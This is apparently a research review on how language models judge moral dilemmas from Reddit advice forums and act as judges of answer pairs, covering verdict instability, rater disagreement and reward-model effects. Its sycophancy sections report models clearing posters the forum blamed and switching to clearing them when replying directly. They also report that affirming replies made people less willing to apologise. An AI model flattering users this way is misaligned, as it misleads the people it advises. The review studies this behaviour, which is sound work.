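The models agreed with themselves much more than with the forum. They agreed with one another as poorly as with the forum, and no two models had an alpha above 0.33. Among the small models, Llama 2 blamed nearly every poster, and Mistral mostly found that everybody or nobody was at fault.

GPT-4 was the best of the seven, but not by a useful margin. Its alpha and mix of verdicts imply that it gave the official verdict on roughly 73% of posts, while clearing every poster would have been right on 76%.

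The seven models gave four different verdicts on one post. A woman's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, asked her to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception, and the woman told her to do it herself. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 cleared the woman, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed her, GPT-4 and Mistral found nobody at fault, and Gemma blamed both sisters. Nearly all the models considered whether to support an anxious person or push her to grow. The top comment blamed the woman because a pregnancy was at stake, a point most of the models overlooked. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose this post for its range of verdicts, so it is not typical. On most posts, three to five of the seven models agreed.

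The models did better as a group. The more models cleared a poster, the larger the average share of commenters who did so, and the same held for blame. The rise was steepest between three and five votes. Sachdeva and van Nuenen conclude that an ensemble approximates the community's consensus, which is consistent with the council's lead in the Moral Dilemma Dataset. But they averaged over large groups of posts, so their result shows only that the models' vote count tracks the split among commenters on average, and errors on individual posts could still be large. Llama 2 and Mistral hardly ever cleared anyone, so most of the information about who was not at fault came from the other five models.

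### Verdicts that change with the telling

If a model's verdict on a disputed post is close to a toss-up, small changes to the post should change the verdict. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the same two researchers took 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash alter each one in 11 ways without changing the underlying conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged the originals and the altered versions. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the one the model gave most often in three runs on the original.

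Trivial edits, such as a new detail about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than the models disagreed with themselves on identical text. Adding lines meant to sway the judge, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing", flipped 10.8%. Retelling the post in the first person without the forum's wording flipped 21.3%, and retelling it in the third person flipped 27.3%. The effect of retelling matters for the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which consists entirely of retellings.

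Verdicts flipped most often when the model had blamed nobody (54.0%) or everybody (50.6%). Verdicts against the narrator flipped 29.8% of the time, and verdicts against the other person flipped 8.9% of the time. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the models blamed him.

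Some of this pattern comes from how often models use each verdict. They blamed the other person on 55.6% of the original posts. A model that redrew its verdict at random from its usual mix would drop a rare verdict nearly every time, but the common one only 44% of the time. Better evidence comes from asking each model for a verdict 15 times on each of 200 posts. The more a model's answers to the original post varied, the more often edits flipped its verdict, though the correlations were modest, from 0.23 to 0.49 in the body of the paper (the abstract gives a higher range).

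"Ambiguous" here means that the model's answers varied or that it spread the blame. The study doesn't compare flips with the commenters' votes, so it shows only that verdicts are unstable where models are undecided. People are probably divided on these posts too, but confirming that would require checking the vote shares.

Changing how the model was asked for a verdict changed its answers more than any edit to the post did. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system message, where developers put standing instructions for a model, changed 22.5%. Giving the model the post with no instructions changed 55.0%. In that condition, another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts. Two people who checked a sample agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, though they agreed on whether the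 reply blamed the narrator 89% of the time.

Without instructions, 21.0% of replies gave no verdict, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The researchers had chosen the posts to balance the verdicts, so 38.2% is higher than a random sample would give, but the fall is still large. Across all the format changes, a verdict was about four times as likely to move from blaming the narrator to clearing the narrator as the other way.

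### Strong agreement that models don't follow

In the studies so far, consensus has gone with better agreement, or at least with steadier verdicts. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) found the reverse on another forum, r/relationship_advice. Van Nuenen gave 11,565 posts to four inexpensive models (DeepSeek v3.2, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, Mistral's Ministral 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) with no instructions, and compared each reply with the highest-scoring substantial comment. The forum has no verdict codes, so he counted words. The leave ratio is the number of words such as "leave" and "break up" divided by the combined number of those words and words such as "stay" and "work on".

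The top comments had an average leave ratio of 0.58. The models' ratios ranged from 0.20 for Ministral to 0.40 for DeepSeek. One poster described a partner who tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top commenter called this "textbook abuse" and told her to leave, while a model's reply was a question about whether she had tried talking openly about how it made her feel.

Van Nuenen then selected posts by the share of comments that used language about leaving. The gap between the top comment and the models was 0.17 on posts where at least half of the comments used such language, 0.30 where at least 70% did, and 0.34 at thresholds of 80% and above. He concludes that there is a limit to how directive models will be, however clear the situation, and that safety training is the most plausible reason.

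The word counts fit a milder explanation. The models did respond to how clear the case was, but from a much lower starting point. On the 153 posts that passed the 70% threshold, the top comments' leave ratio rose from 0.58 to 0.87, and the models' average rose from 0.30 to 0.46. (These averages give a gap of 0.41, not the 0.30 in the series, so the series must use a different calculation.) The models used the language of leaving at about half the commenters' rate in both sets of posts, so the gap widened as the commenters' rate rose.

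Selecting posts by one kind of comment also partly determines the result. If a post qualifies only when most commenters say "leave", the top comment will nearly always advise leaving, and any other adviser, human or not, will tend to do so less often. Van Nuenen did not test posts where nearly everybody advised staying. Models that tend to recommend conversation might match the forum very well on those.

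### Models that side with the narrator

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters its user more than the facts warrant. Forum posts are useful for testing this because commenters often tell posters things they don't want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, collected 2,000 posts on which commenters had blamed the poster. On average, eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others cleared the poster of blame in 51% of these cases.

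*ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, reports that models missed the poster's fault 44% of the time and were right on 66% of posts overall. If the test had equal numbers of blamed and cleared posters, the models would have blamed about 24% of the posters the forum cleared. Li and colleagues found a similar imbalance on posts the forum had more or less settled.

A judge can excuse many people who were at fault and blame few who weren't for reasons other than flattery. The forum clears about three posters in four, so a judge that falls back on the usual verdict when unsure will show this imbalance. A judge with more lenient standards than the forum could show it too.

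One way to test for leniency is to tell the same conflict twice, once from each side. A judge with unusual but consistent standards should blame the same person both times. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that Cheng's team found that models took both sides in nearly half of such cases. Two later studies reuse the method: *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) with 1,000 pairs of posts, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) with 1,591. Both allow only YTA or NTA as an answer. A model that judges nobody to be at fault would therefore clear both narrators, so some of the cases counted as taking both sides are consistent judgments.

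*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the same forum posts as independent evaluators and in replies to the poster. When replying to the poster, all seven switched from blaming the poster to clearing them significantly more often than the reverse. Because the dispute and the model were the same in both cases, a lenient standard or a habit of giving the usual verdict cannot explain the change, which must come from addressing the person who is asking.

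In at least one small model, this habit appears when the model is trained on example conversations. *Don't Blame The Preferences* scores replies from SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, to posters whom the forum had blamed, at successive stages of training. The model offered emotional validation in 14% of replies before any training as an assistant, 62% after training on example conversations, and 53% in its finished form, after it had also trained on preferences between answers. The 14% is rough because the researchers could keep only about a third of the earliest model's replies. These figures also don't measure verdicts, since a reply can comfort people and still tell them that they were wrong.

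Cheng and colleagues also tested how such replies affect people by having 1,604 participants either read about a dispute or discuss one of their own with a model. Those who got affirming replies were more convinced they were in the right and less willing to apologize or make amends than those who got critical ones. They also rated the affirming replies as better.

### How both patterns can hold

Models can agree with people most on consensus cases overall and still misjudge some of the cases where consensus is strongest. The Moral Dilemma Dataset's averages combine cases where the forum agrees that someone was at fault with cases where it agrees that they weren't, and the forum usually finds people not at fault.

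Suppose commenters nearly all agree on 100 posts, clearing the poster in 80 and blaming the poster in 20. A model that clears the poster in 97% of the 80 and in half of the 20 agrees with the forum on about 88 posts, which looks like close agreement on consensus cases. But a researcher who collects only posts where the forum blamed the poster, as Cheng and colleagues did, will find that the same model disagrees with the forum on half of them.

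Russo and colleagues found this imbalance before they rewrote their posts. They compared the distributions of verdicts using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On original posts, the divergence was 0.12 where more than 90% of commenters sided with the narrator and above 0.35 where more than 90% were against the narrator. After GPT-4o mini retold the posts without the narrator, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14, so consensus predicted agreement in both directions only in the retold versions.

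The studies also prompted models differently. Russo and colleagues asked for an impartial verdict in one of two words, which leaves no room for tact, while van Nuenen gave models a person's story and let them write whatever they liked. Two results suggest that much of the difference in findings comes from the prompts. Narrator blame fell from 38.2% to 9.2% when *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* dropped its instructions. In a side experiment, van Nuenen asked models to reply as a commenter on the forum would, which closed 38% of the gap in recommendations to leave, so the models could produce more of the forum's advice than they did by default.

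The two patterns therefore concern different situations. A judge with no stake in a dispute who leans to one side will differ most from people on evenly split cases, where the lean has the most effect, while an adviser who avoids unwelcome messages will differ most where nearly everyone would deliver one. People who ask a chatbot about their own quarrels are in the second situation, so the Moral Dilemma Dataset figures probably make models look closer to the forum than their users would find them.

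### What the votes measure

The forum has more than 22 million members, but Russo and colleagues note that its commenters are English-speaking, probably mostly Western, and comfortable with airing private matters online. A model that disagrees with their verdicts may be closer to what people elsewhere think. Cheng and colleagues similarly say that their human baseline is likely to reflect American norms.

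The commenters also hear only one side of the dispute, and they can read each other's verdicts before giving their own. Someone who agrees with a comment can vote it up instead of writing another, so the number of comments giving each verdict is only a rough guide to how many readers agree with it. Russo and colleagues based their consensus scores on that number. Sachdeva and van Nuenen took the official verdict from the single highest-scoring comment, so two studies can record different human verdicts on the same post.

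Van Nuenen argues that voting on r/relationship_advice also rewards certainty and makes mixed feelings less visible. Controlling behavior accounts for 8% of all the posts he studied and 28% of those with a strong consensus to leave. He suggests that commenters are most certain when a post fits a familiar story, which is not necessarily when the situation is worst. A high consensus score could then mean that the case is clear, or that commenters have seen many like it and stopped looking closely.

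The models' exposure to the forum in training is the hardest of these problems to fix. Russo and colleagues removed retold posts that GPT-4o mini could still recognize as the forum's, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts that, as far as they could tell, were written after their models' training data ended. These steps make it less likely that a model had read a particular post, but it could still have learned from thousands of others how the forum tends to judge, which probably explains some of the agreement. Russo and colleagues' filter also kept only the 7.2% of retellings least like a typical post, so the remaining dilemmas may be unusual in other ways.

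Exposure to the forum in training does not explain the models' leniency. The forum's threads include a great many posters being told they were wrong, and the seven models in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* were able to judge a poster to be wrong when someone else was asking.

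## Language-model judges comparing two answers when raters disagree

In the studies so far, models mostly judged what people did or should do. AI developers more often need a judge to choose the better of two answers to a user's request, and raters disagree about that choice too. Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagree and how a language-model judge handles the pairs they disagree on.

### Which pairs count as disputed

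MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters compared each pair, chose an answer or called a tie, and rated any preference as slight or significant. For the roughly 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, counting a difference of one point as slight and anything larger as significant.

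A pair of answers counts as diverging if its raters disagreed about which was better, unless each rater either called a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverge.

A single dissenter can be enough for a pair to count as diverging, so many of these pairs are probably not contested cases. If 88% of people preferred the same answer in each pair, at least one of four raters would still dissent on about 40% of pairs (1 − 0.88⁴). Zhang and colleagues also report a stricter group, in which some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. These pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

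The raters' chance-corrected agreement was 0.27 on MultiPref and 0.39 on HelpSteer2. Agreement this low limits how well anyone can check a judge against people. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for validating judges, found that a judge answering at random starts to pass once human agreement falls below 0.1, and recommends the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. MultiPref as a whole meets that condition if the two papers' statistics are comparable, but its diverging pairs alone almost certainly would not.

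### What the raters disagreed about

The team read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each collection and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three team members then labeled 50 more pairs from each collection and agreed moderately well on the causes (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
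|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Length | A long and a short answer about necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists or headings for comparing two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A simple or a technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
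| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A false statement that some raters missed | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements concern length, format or unclear requests, and have little to do with morals. The ones that involve values are in the rows for safety, for complying or refusing, and for two different refusals. Those rows cover between 20% and 41% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, depending on how much they overlap, or about 8% to 16% of all its pairs. In HelpSteer2 they cover at most about 1% of all pairs. MultiPref probably has more of them because it includes requests from Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which people tried to get harmful replies out of a chatbot.

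Even these disputes aren't all about right and wrong. For example, raters comparing two refusals may agree that the chatbot should decline and disagree only about whether it should also lecture the user.

### How often the judge named a winner

Zhang and colleagues gave the pairs to a language-model judge, which they do not name, using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for ranking chatbots. The judge could call a tie, and the table gives the share of pairs for which it picked a winner.

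| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, strict group | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed, but much less often when most raters had called a tie. So it could often detect that two answers were about equally good, but not that people would disagree about which was better.

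Two answers that most raters call tied are probably alike, whereas answers that divide raters usually differ in some obvious way, such as one having 356 words and the other 53. A judge that prefers long answers will confidently pick the longer one, as a person with the same preference would.

The result is weaker on HelpSteer2, where the judge named a winner on 57.3% of diverging pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones. If the judge was tested only on the 500 HelpSteer2 pairs that the team held out for its other tests, about 120 of them diverged, and a seven-point gap could easily be chance. The gap disappears on the strict group. The table also doesn't show which answer the judge chose, so we can't tell whether it sided with the majority.

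Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call a tie when raters' preferences diverge, because otherwise a benchmark penalizes developers who adopt a consistent policy for divisive requests, such as refusing whenever some users would want a refusal. This is a reasonable complaint, but a tie doesn't record how the raters split. If three of four raters prefer an answer, counting it as three-quarters of a win would record both the majority and the dissent.

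### Split refusals

On diverging pairs from the harmlessness data where one answer complied and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time, chose the refusal 18% of the time and called a tie on the rest. Zhang and colleagues don't report which answer most raters preferred on these pairs, so the judge might have produced some of this lean by following the majority.

When both answers were refusals, the judge favored the more elaborate ones. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, and those that prescribed a solution won 74%. Refusals that criticized the user's request or values won 65%, while those that simply said the model could not comply won only 22%. The elaborate refusals were probably also longer, so length may explain some of the preference.

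The researchers also checked WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges replies to real users' requests. They ranked the requests by expected disagreement, using a reward model that predicts the spread of ratings, and read the top 50. In 21 of these, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying reply every time. In six unclear requests, a chatbot had asked the user to clarify, and that reply lost five times.

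Such cases are mixed, and only the first of these two examples is a disagreement about values. One user wanted a story in which one video-game character flirtatiously chokes another. GPT-4 Turbo wrote it and scored 8, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and scored 4. Another user linked to a picture of an integral. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered as though it could see the picture and scored 8, while GPT-4 Turbo said it couldn't view images and scored 3.

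Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive requests from general benchmarks. This would be fairer to cautious chatbots, but it would also remove many of the contested moral cases, as the filters in ETHICS did.

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, seems to find the opposite tendency in 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users submit a request and choose between two replies. A classifier with 88% accuracy identified the refusals that cited ethical reasons. These won 8% of the time with users, 31% with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama 3 70B. Refusals that cited a technical limitation showed no such gap. After adjusting for length and similar factors, citing a technical limitation lowered a reply's chance of winning by 20 percentage points with both users and GPT-4o, while citing ethics lowered it by 32 points with users and 12 with GPT-4o.

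Newer judges show a milder version of the same pattern. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with people on 27,734 pairs of answers. The researchers used a program to find recurring differences between answers and estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning. Fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request helped an answer about six points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with people.

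GPT-5.1 also judged pairs of comments from a Reddit forum for legal advice. Compared with the forum's voters, it gave more weight to clarifying facts and formal processes, and less to suing or installing surveillance. This fits van Nuenen's finding that models hold back from directive advice. But GPT-5.1 agreed with the voters on only about 30% of pairs from this forum and another for academics. Guessing would give 50%, so one would want to rule out a mistake in matching votes to comments before reading much into the result.

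The two leans are compatible, because Pasch's judges also preferred compliance. With GPT-4o as the judge, ethical refusals lost 50% of the time and won 31%. Excluding ties, they lost 62% of the time with GPT-4o, 68% with Llama 3 70B and 86% with users. The corresponding figure in Zhang and colleagues' split pairs was 79%. A judge with a moderate, fixed preference for compliance would look too permissive on pairs where people are split and too strict on pairs where nearly everyone wants an answer. This explanation is only plausible, because the judges, prompts and requests all differed between the two studies.

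The human baselines differ as well. Chatbot Arena's users judged replies to their own requests, so they were not neutral judges of whether a refusal was reasonable. MultiPref's paid raters judged replies to requests that other people had written, some of which were meant to provoke.

A choice between complying and refusing also leaves out partial compliance. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. When raters disagree over whether to comply or refuse, a partial answer might satisfy both sides.

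### How rarely judges call ties

Some judges rarely call a tie, so they pick a winner even on pairs where raters disagree. The table compares these judges' tie rates with those of users who saw the same pairs.

| Judge | Material | Judge's ties | Users' ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Answers to search queries | 4% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary chatbot replies | 9% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | Ordinary chatbot replies | 3% | 31% |
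| GPT-4o | Ethical refusals | 19% | 41% |
| Llama 3 70B | Ethical refusals | 15% | 41% |

The first row comes from *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from Pasch. In the search study, GPT-4.1 called a tie on 4.25% of 5,103 single-turn queries, while users called a tie on 20.5% and rated both answers bad on another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 picked a winner in roughly nine in ten of the pairs that users had rated tied or both bad, based on the published counts.

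The prompt probably contributed. It instructed GPT-4.1 to call a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Two good answers that took different approaches would not count as a tie, and such pairs are the most likely to divide people.

How often a judge rates two answers as equal also depends on the form of the question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked to choose A, B or a tie, almost always named a winner. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, it gave two answers the same score 67% of the time.

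Some judges call ties often. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared texts for relevance to a search query and judged between 24% and more than 45% of pairs to be ties, with more ties on harder comparisons. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) used a task closer to moral judgment, in which models and three human annotators answered questions about court opinions and dissents and could choose "hard to say". The models were less certain on questions where the annotators agreed less. This is evidence that models can be less certain where people disagree, at least when "hard to say" is an available answer.

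More ties would not necessarily mean better judging. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as correct when two answers have the same substance, and as a loss of information when one is moderately better. A pair that divides people fits neither description, because the answers differ in substance and neither is better for everybody. A judge that can only choose A, B or a tie cannot report that people disagree.

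### Experts, crowds and swapped answers

Half of MultiPref's raters were online crowd workers and half were screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where both crowd workers gave the same verdict and so did both experts. The groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. On 246 items from MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5%.

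Ordinary disagreement between individuals could produce the whole 9.2% reversal rate, so these reversals don't show that experts and crowds have different standards. Suppose two experts and two crowd raters came from one population that split 80 to 20 on every pair of answers, with no ties. Each group would be unanimous for the majority answer with probability 0.64 and for the other with probability 0.04. Among pairs where both groups were unanimous, they would choose opposite winners 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68² = 11% of the time.

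Jha's test of language-model judges is better evidence of a difference between the crowd and the experts. He gave each of three open models a sample of 2,500 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Each model agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, on the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders. On pairs where the two majorities differed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matched the crowd 46% of the time, the experts 34% and neither 20%.

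Jha can't explain the lean. He first attributed it to noise, which predicts a stronger lean in more consistent judges, but he withdrew this explanation because those judges leaned less. He suggests that the models' training data may have come mostly from paid crowd workers, but he could not test this. A developer who reports that a judge agrees with people 70% of the time should also report which people the judge was compared with.

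The order of the answers had a larger effect than the choice of raters. When Jha swapped the two answers, the three judges reversed their verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. A judge choosing at random without ties would reverse half of the time, so Jha's description of a single-order verdict as close to a coin flip is fair for the first judge but overstates the problem for the other two. Output format also mattered. With the same prompt, one judge's bare-symbol answers matched its structured replies on only 47% of 500 pairs.

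A common remedy for order effects is to ask the judge in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie. By Jha's figures, this would produce ties on a quarter to nearly half of all pairs, but he doesn't report whether reversals were more common when raters disagreed. If they weren't, a tie wouldn't be a sign of disagreement among raters.

### The same observations, weighed differently

A language-model judge with a stable preference can pick a clear winner even when people are split. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how this happens in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 models choose between the answers in 50,013 pairs and, separately, say which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as detail, clarity or harmfulness.

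When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, disagreeing about how much specificity and insight should count. All 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other answer more insightful.

Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gives to attributes such as empathy and correctness. They fitted a formula that predicts a judge's choices from how it compares the two answers on each attribute. Each judge's weights were stable, but they differed between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

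Seven people who rated a small, hand-picked set of 21 disputed pairs showed the same pattern, with 57.6% agreement on the winner and 92.8% on the attributes. The 85.9% figure is somewhat inflated because it counts only comparisons on which each judge gave the same judgment whichever order the two answers appeared in. Judges that chose different winners agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

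That last figure matters most for moral requests. If judges nearly always agree about which answer is more harmful, their disputes over refusals are mostly about how much harm should count against helpfulness. More information doesn't resolve that kind of disagreement, and a judge decides it the same way each time because it weighs harm against helpfulness in its own fixed way.

### What a training label records

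Developers also use judges' verdicts to train chatbots. On a divided pair, the label then records a clear preference that people don't share.

Suppose that, across many similar requests, 55% of people prefer an answer that complies and 45% prefer a refusal. If one person labels each pair, about 55% of the labels will favor compliance, and a reward model can learn that opinion is nearly even. If developers take the majority of five votes, the share rises to 59%. With a language-model judge that always prefers compliance, it would be 100%. If the judge favored compliance as often as in Zhang and colleagues' split refusal cases, the share would be 79% of the verdicts that named a winner.

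Most reward models give each answer a score and use the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the probability that people prefer A to B at 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score)). Labels that split 55 to 45 fit best when the complying answer scores 0.2 higher, while a 79 to 21 split fits best with a gap of 1.3.

Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. The standard form of this training multiplies the odds of complying by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 1, a chatbot that originally complied half of the time complies 55% of the time after training on the first set of labels and 79% after training on the second. With β at 0.1, it complies 88% of the time after the first and practically always after the second. A weak penalty therefore exaggerates a narrow majority even when the labels are accurate,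 and a one-sided judge exaggerates it much more.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the two collections. The models scored the two answers in a diverging pair about as far apart as those in an agreed pair, though on HelpSteer2 a model trained to predict average ratings scored diverging answers somewhat closer together (1.22 points apart, against 1.57 for agreed pairs). Training on every vote instead of the majority made the models less confident overall, but they still did not distinguish diverging pairs from agreed ones.

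*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, offers the untested hypothesis that reward models will be most overconfident where confidence is least justified. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this hypothesis, but most of their answer pairs concern style, so the results don't show how large the effect is for moral requests.

### Newer judges and explicitly moral pairs

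No study appears to have given newer judges pairs of answers to explicitly moral questions and sorted the results by how much raters disagreed. Wedgwood and colleagues tested recent models, but on general requests and without sorting by disagreement. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* compared 40 judges with people on hate speech, but the judges scored individual texts. It found that a judge can respond to the same moral considerations as people and still misjudge their strength. This resembles the difference in weights that Cao and colleagues found.

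The closest test on moral pairs asks which of two people is better rather than which of two answers. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten models and 25 participants judged which person was morally better, given what each had done. In five of the ten pairs that the participants judged, one person had done one very good thing and one mildly bad thing, while the other had done two mildly good things. On these pairs, the participants' agreement with the models' overall favorite was not reliably different from 50%.

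Participants may have been divided on each pair, or may have strongly agreed with the models on some pairs and strongly disagreed on others. The models' favorite is also an average over ten models, so it doesn't show how firmly any one model chose.

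## Whether models can tell which cases will divide people

A language model that rates an act acceptable in 32 runs out of 32 may still contain information that people are split over it, just as a person can be sure that nobody owes a brother his tuition and still expect half the family to disagree. The one-sided verdicts in the forum and kidney studies therefore don't show whether models lack information about human disagreement or researchers just never asked for it.

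Researchers have asked models for a verdict, an average, or the spread of people's answers. A request for a verdict (is it acceptable not to pay?) doesn't prompt the model to mention that others would answer differently. Strimling and colleagues asked for averages in their study of etiquette, but an average doesn't show how far people differ. Only a request for the spread (of 100 people, how many would call this acceptable?) is about disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) criticizes earlier researchers on these grounds for asking models to label sentence pairs without mentioning possible disagreement, then checking whether the answers varied as human labels do. A model might do better if the instructions matched the test.

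### Stating a spread and answering with one

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compares three ways to get a distribution of answers from a model: reading the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, having it write a sequence of 30 answers, and having it state percentages. In a test with heads and tails, the probabilities were badly calibrated, but the written sequences and stated percentages were not. On survey questions, models matched human opinion better when they stated percentages than when they produced answers. The paper's term for this difference is the knowledge-to-simulation gap.

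*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared two ways of getting models to predict the spread of human answers to the World Values Survey, which covers people's beliefs in 66 countries and regions. Three open models answered as a typical member of a country's population, and separately stated what percentage of that population would give each answer. Entropy, the paper's measure of spread, averaged 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages, and only 0.17 to 0.51 for the probabilities the models assigned when answering as a typical member. The models therefore slightly overstated disagreement when asked for percentages, but showed far too little of it in their own answers. Both methods identified the most common human answer about equally well, so the stated percentages were better only at capturing the spread.

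The low spread isn't clearly a mistake, since a typical member of a population might well give the typical answer every time. A clearer problem is that on 37% of the questions, a model's most likely answer differed from the one it reported as most common. Some of these mismatches are probably near-ties, because opinion on the survey is fairly flat and a small error can change which answer ranks first.

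Stated percentages can also score well because human opinion happens to be evenly split. The percentages from OLMo 3.1 32B matched opinion in Mongolia better than in any other country but one, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian opinion being nearly even across the options, so that any evenly spread guess would match it. Such a guess also does well on contested cases but fails on consensus cases, so a fair test of stated percentages has to include both.

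Models were often far off even when they directly stated how people's answers were split. Across six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and three collections of survey questions, the stated percentages differed from the human ones by an average of 28.8 points, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares for each answer. For a question with two answers, this equals the gap that Russo and colleagues used for forum verdicts, but most of these questions have more options. Two of the collections also consist of questions chosen because people disagree about them.

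Newer general-purpose models also underestimate how much people differ, although they predict the population's average better than models trained on behavioral data do. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found this by testing 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on records of economic games and answers to personality questionnaires.

None of these tests covers moral cases. No study published in 2026 appears to have asked current models to state the vote share on individual moral dilemmas, although the forum data would allow it. The evidence on moral cases comes from indirect signals and from attempts to make models answer with more variety.

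### Uncertainty in a judge's scores

When a language-model judge scores an answer from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each possible score, and researchers usually keep only the most likely score. The rest of the distribution might be useful, because a wide spread could indicate that people would disagree. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B as judges and 961 pairs of MT-Bench answers that more than one person had compared. They correlated the standard deviation of the judge's distribution with that of the human judgments.

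For GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.19 to 0.27, depending on the prompt. For Llama, they were 0.14 to 0.24 when it scored answers and about zero when it chose the better answer. On 1,000 single answers from HelpSteer2, GPT-4o's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.24 for helpfulness and 0.36 for correctness, but not at all for complexity or verbosity.

These correlations are low, but the small number of human judgments limits how high they could go. MT-Bench's counts imply about 2.6 judgments for each of the 961 pairs, which gives only a very rough measure of how divided opinion is. If the true splits range evenly from 50–50 to unanimous and nobody calls a tie, even a judge that predicted every split exactly would correlate at only about 0.31 with the disagreement between two raters, and about 0.43 with the disagreement among three. GPT-4o's correlation may therefore be at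 least half the highest possible. The signal is weak but seems real, at least for questions about writing, coding and general knowledge.

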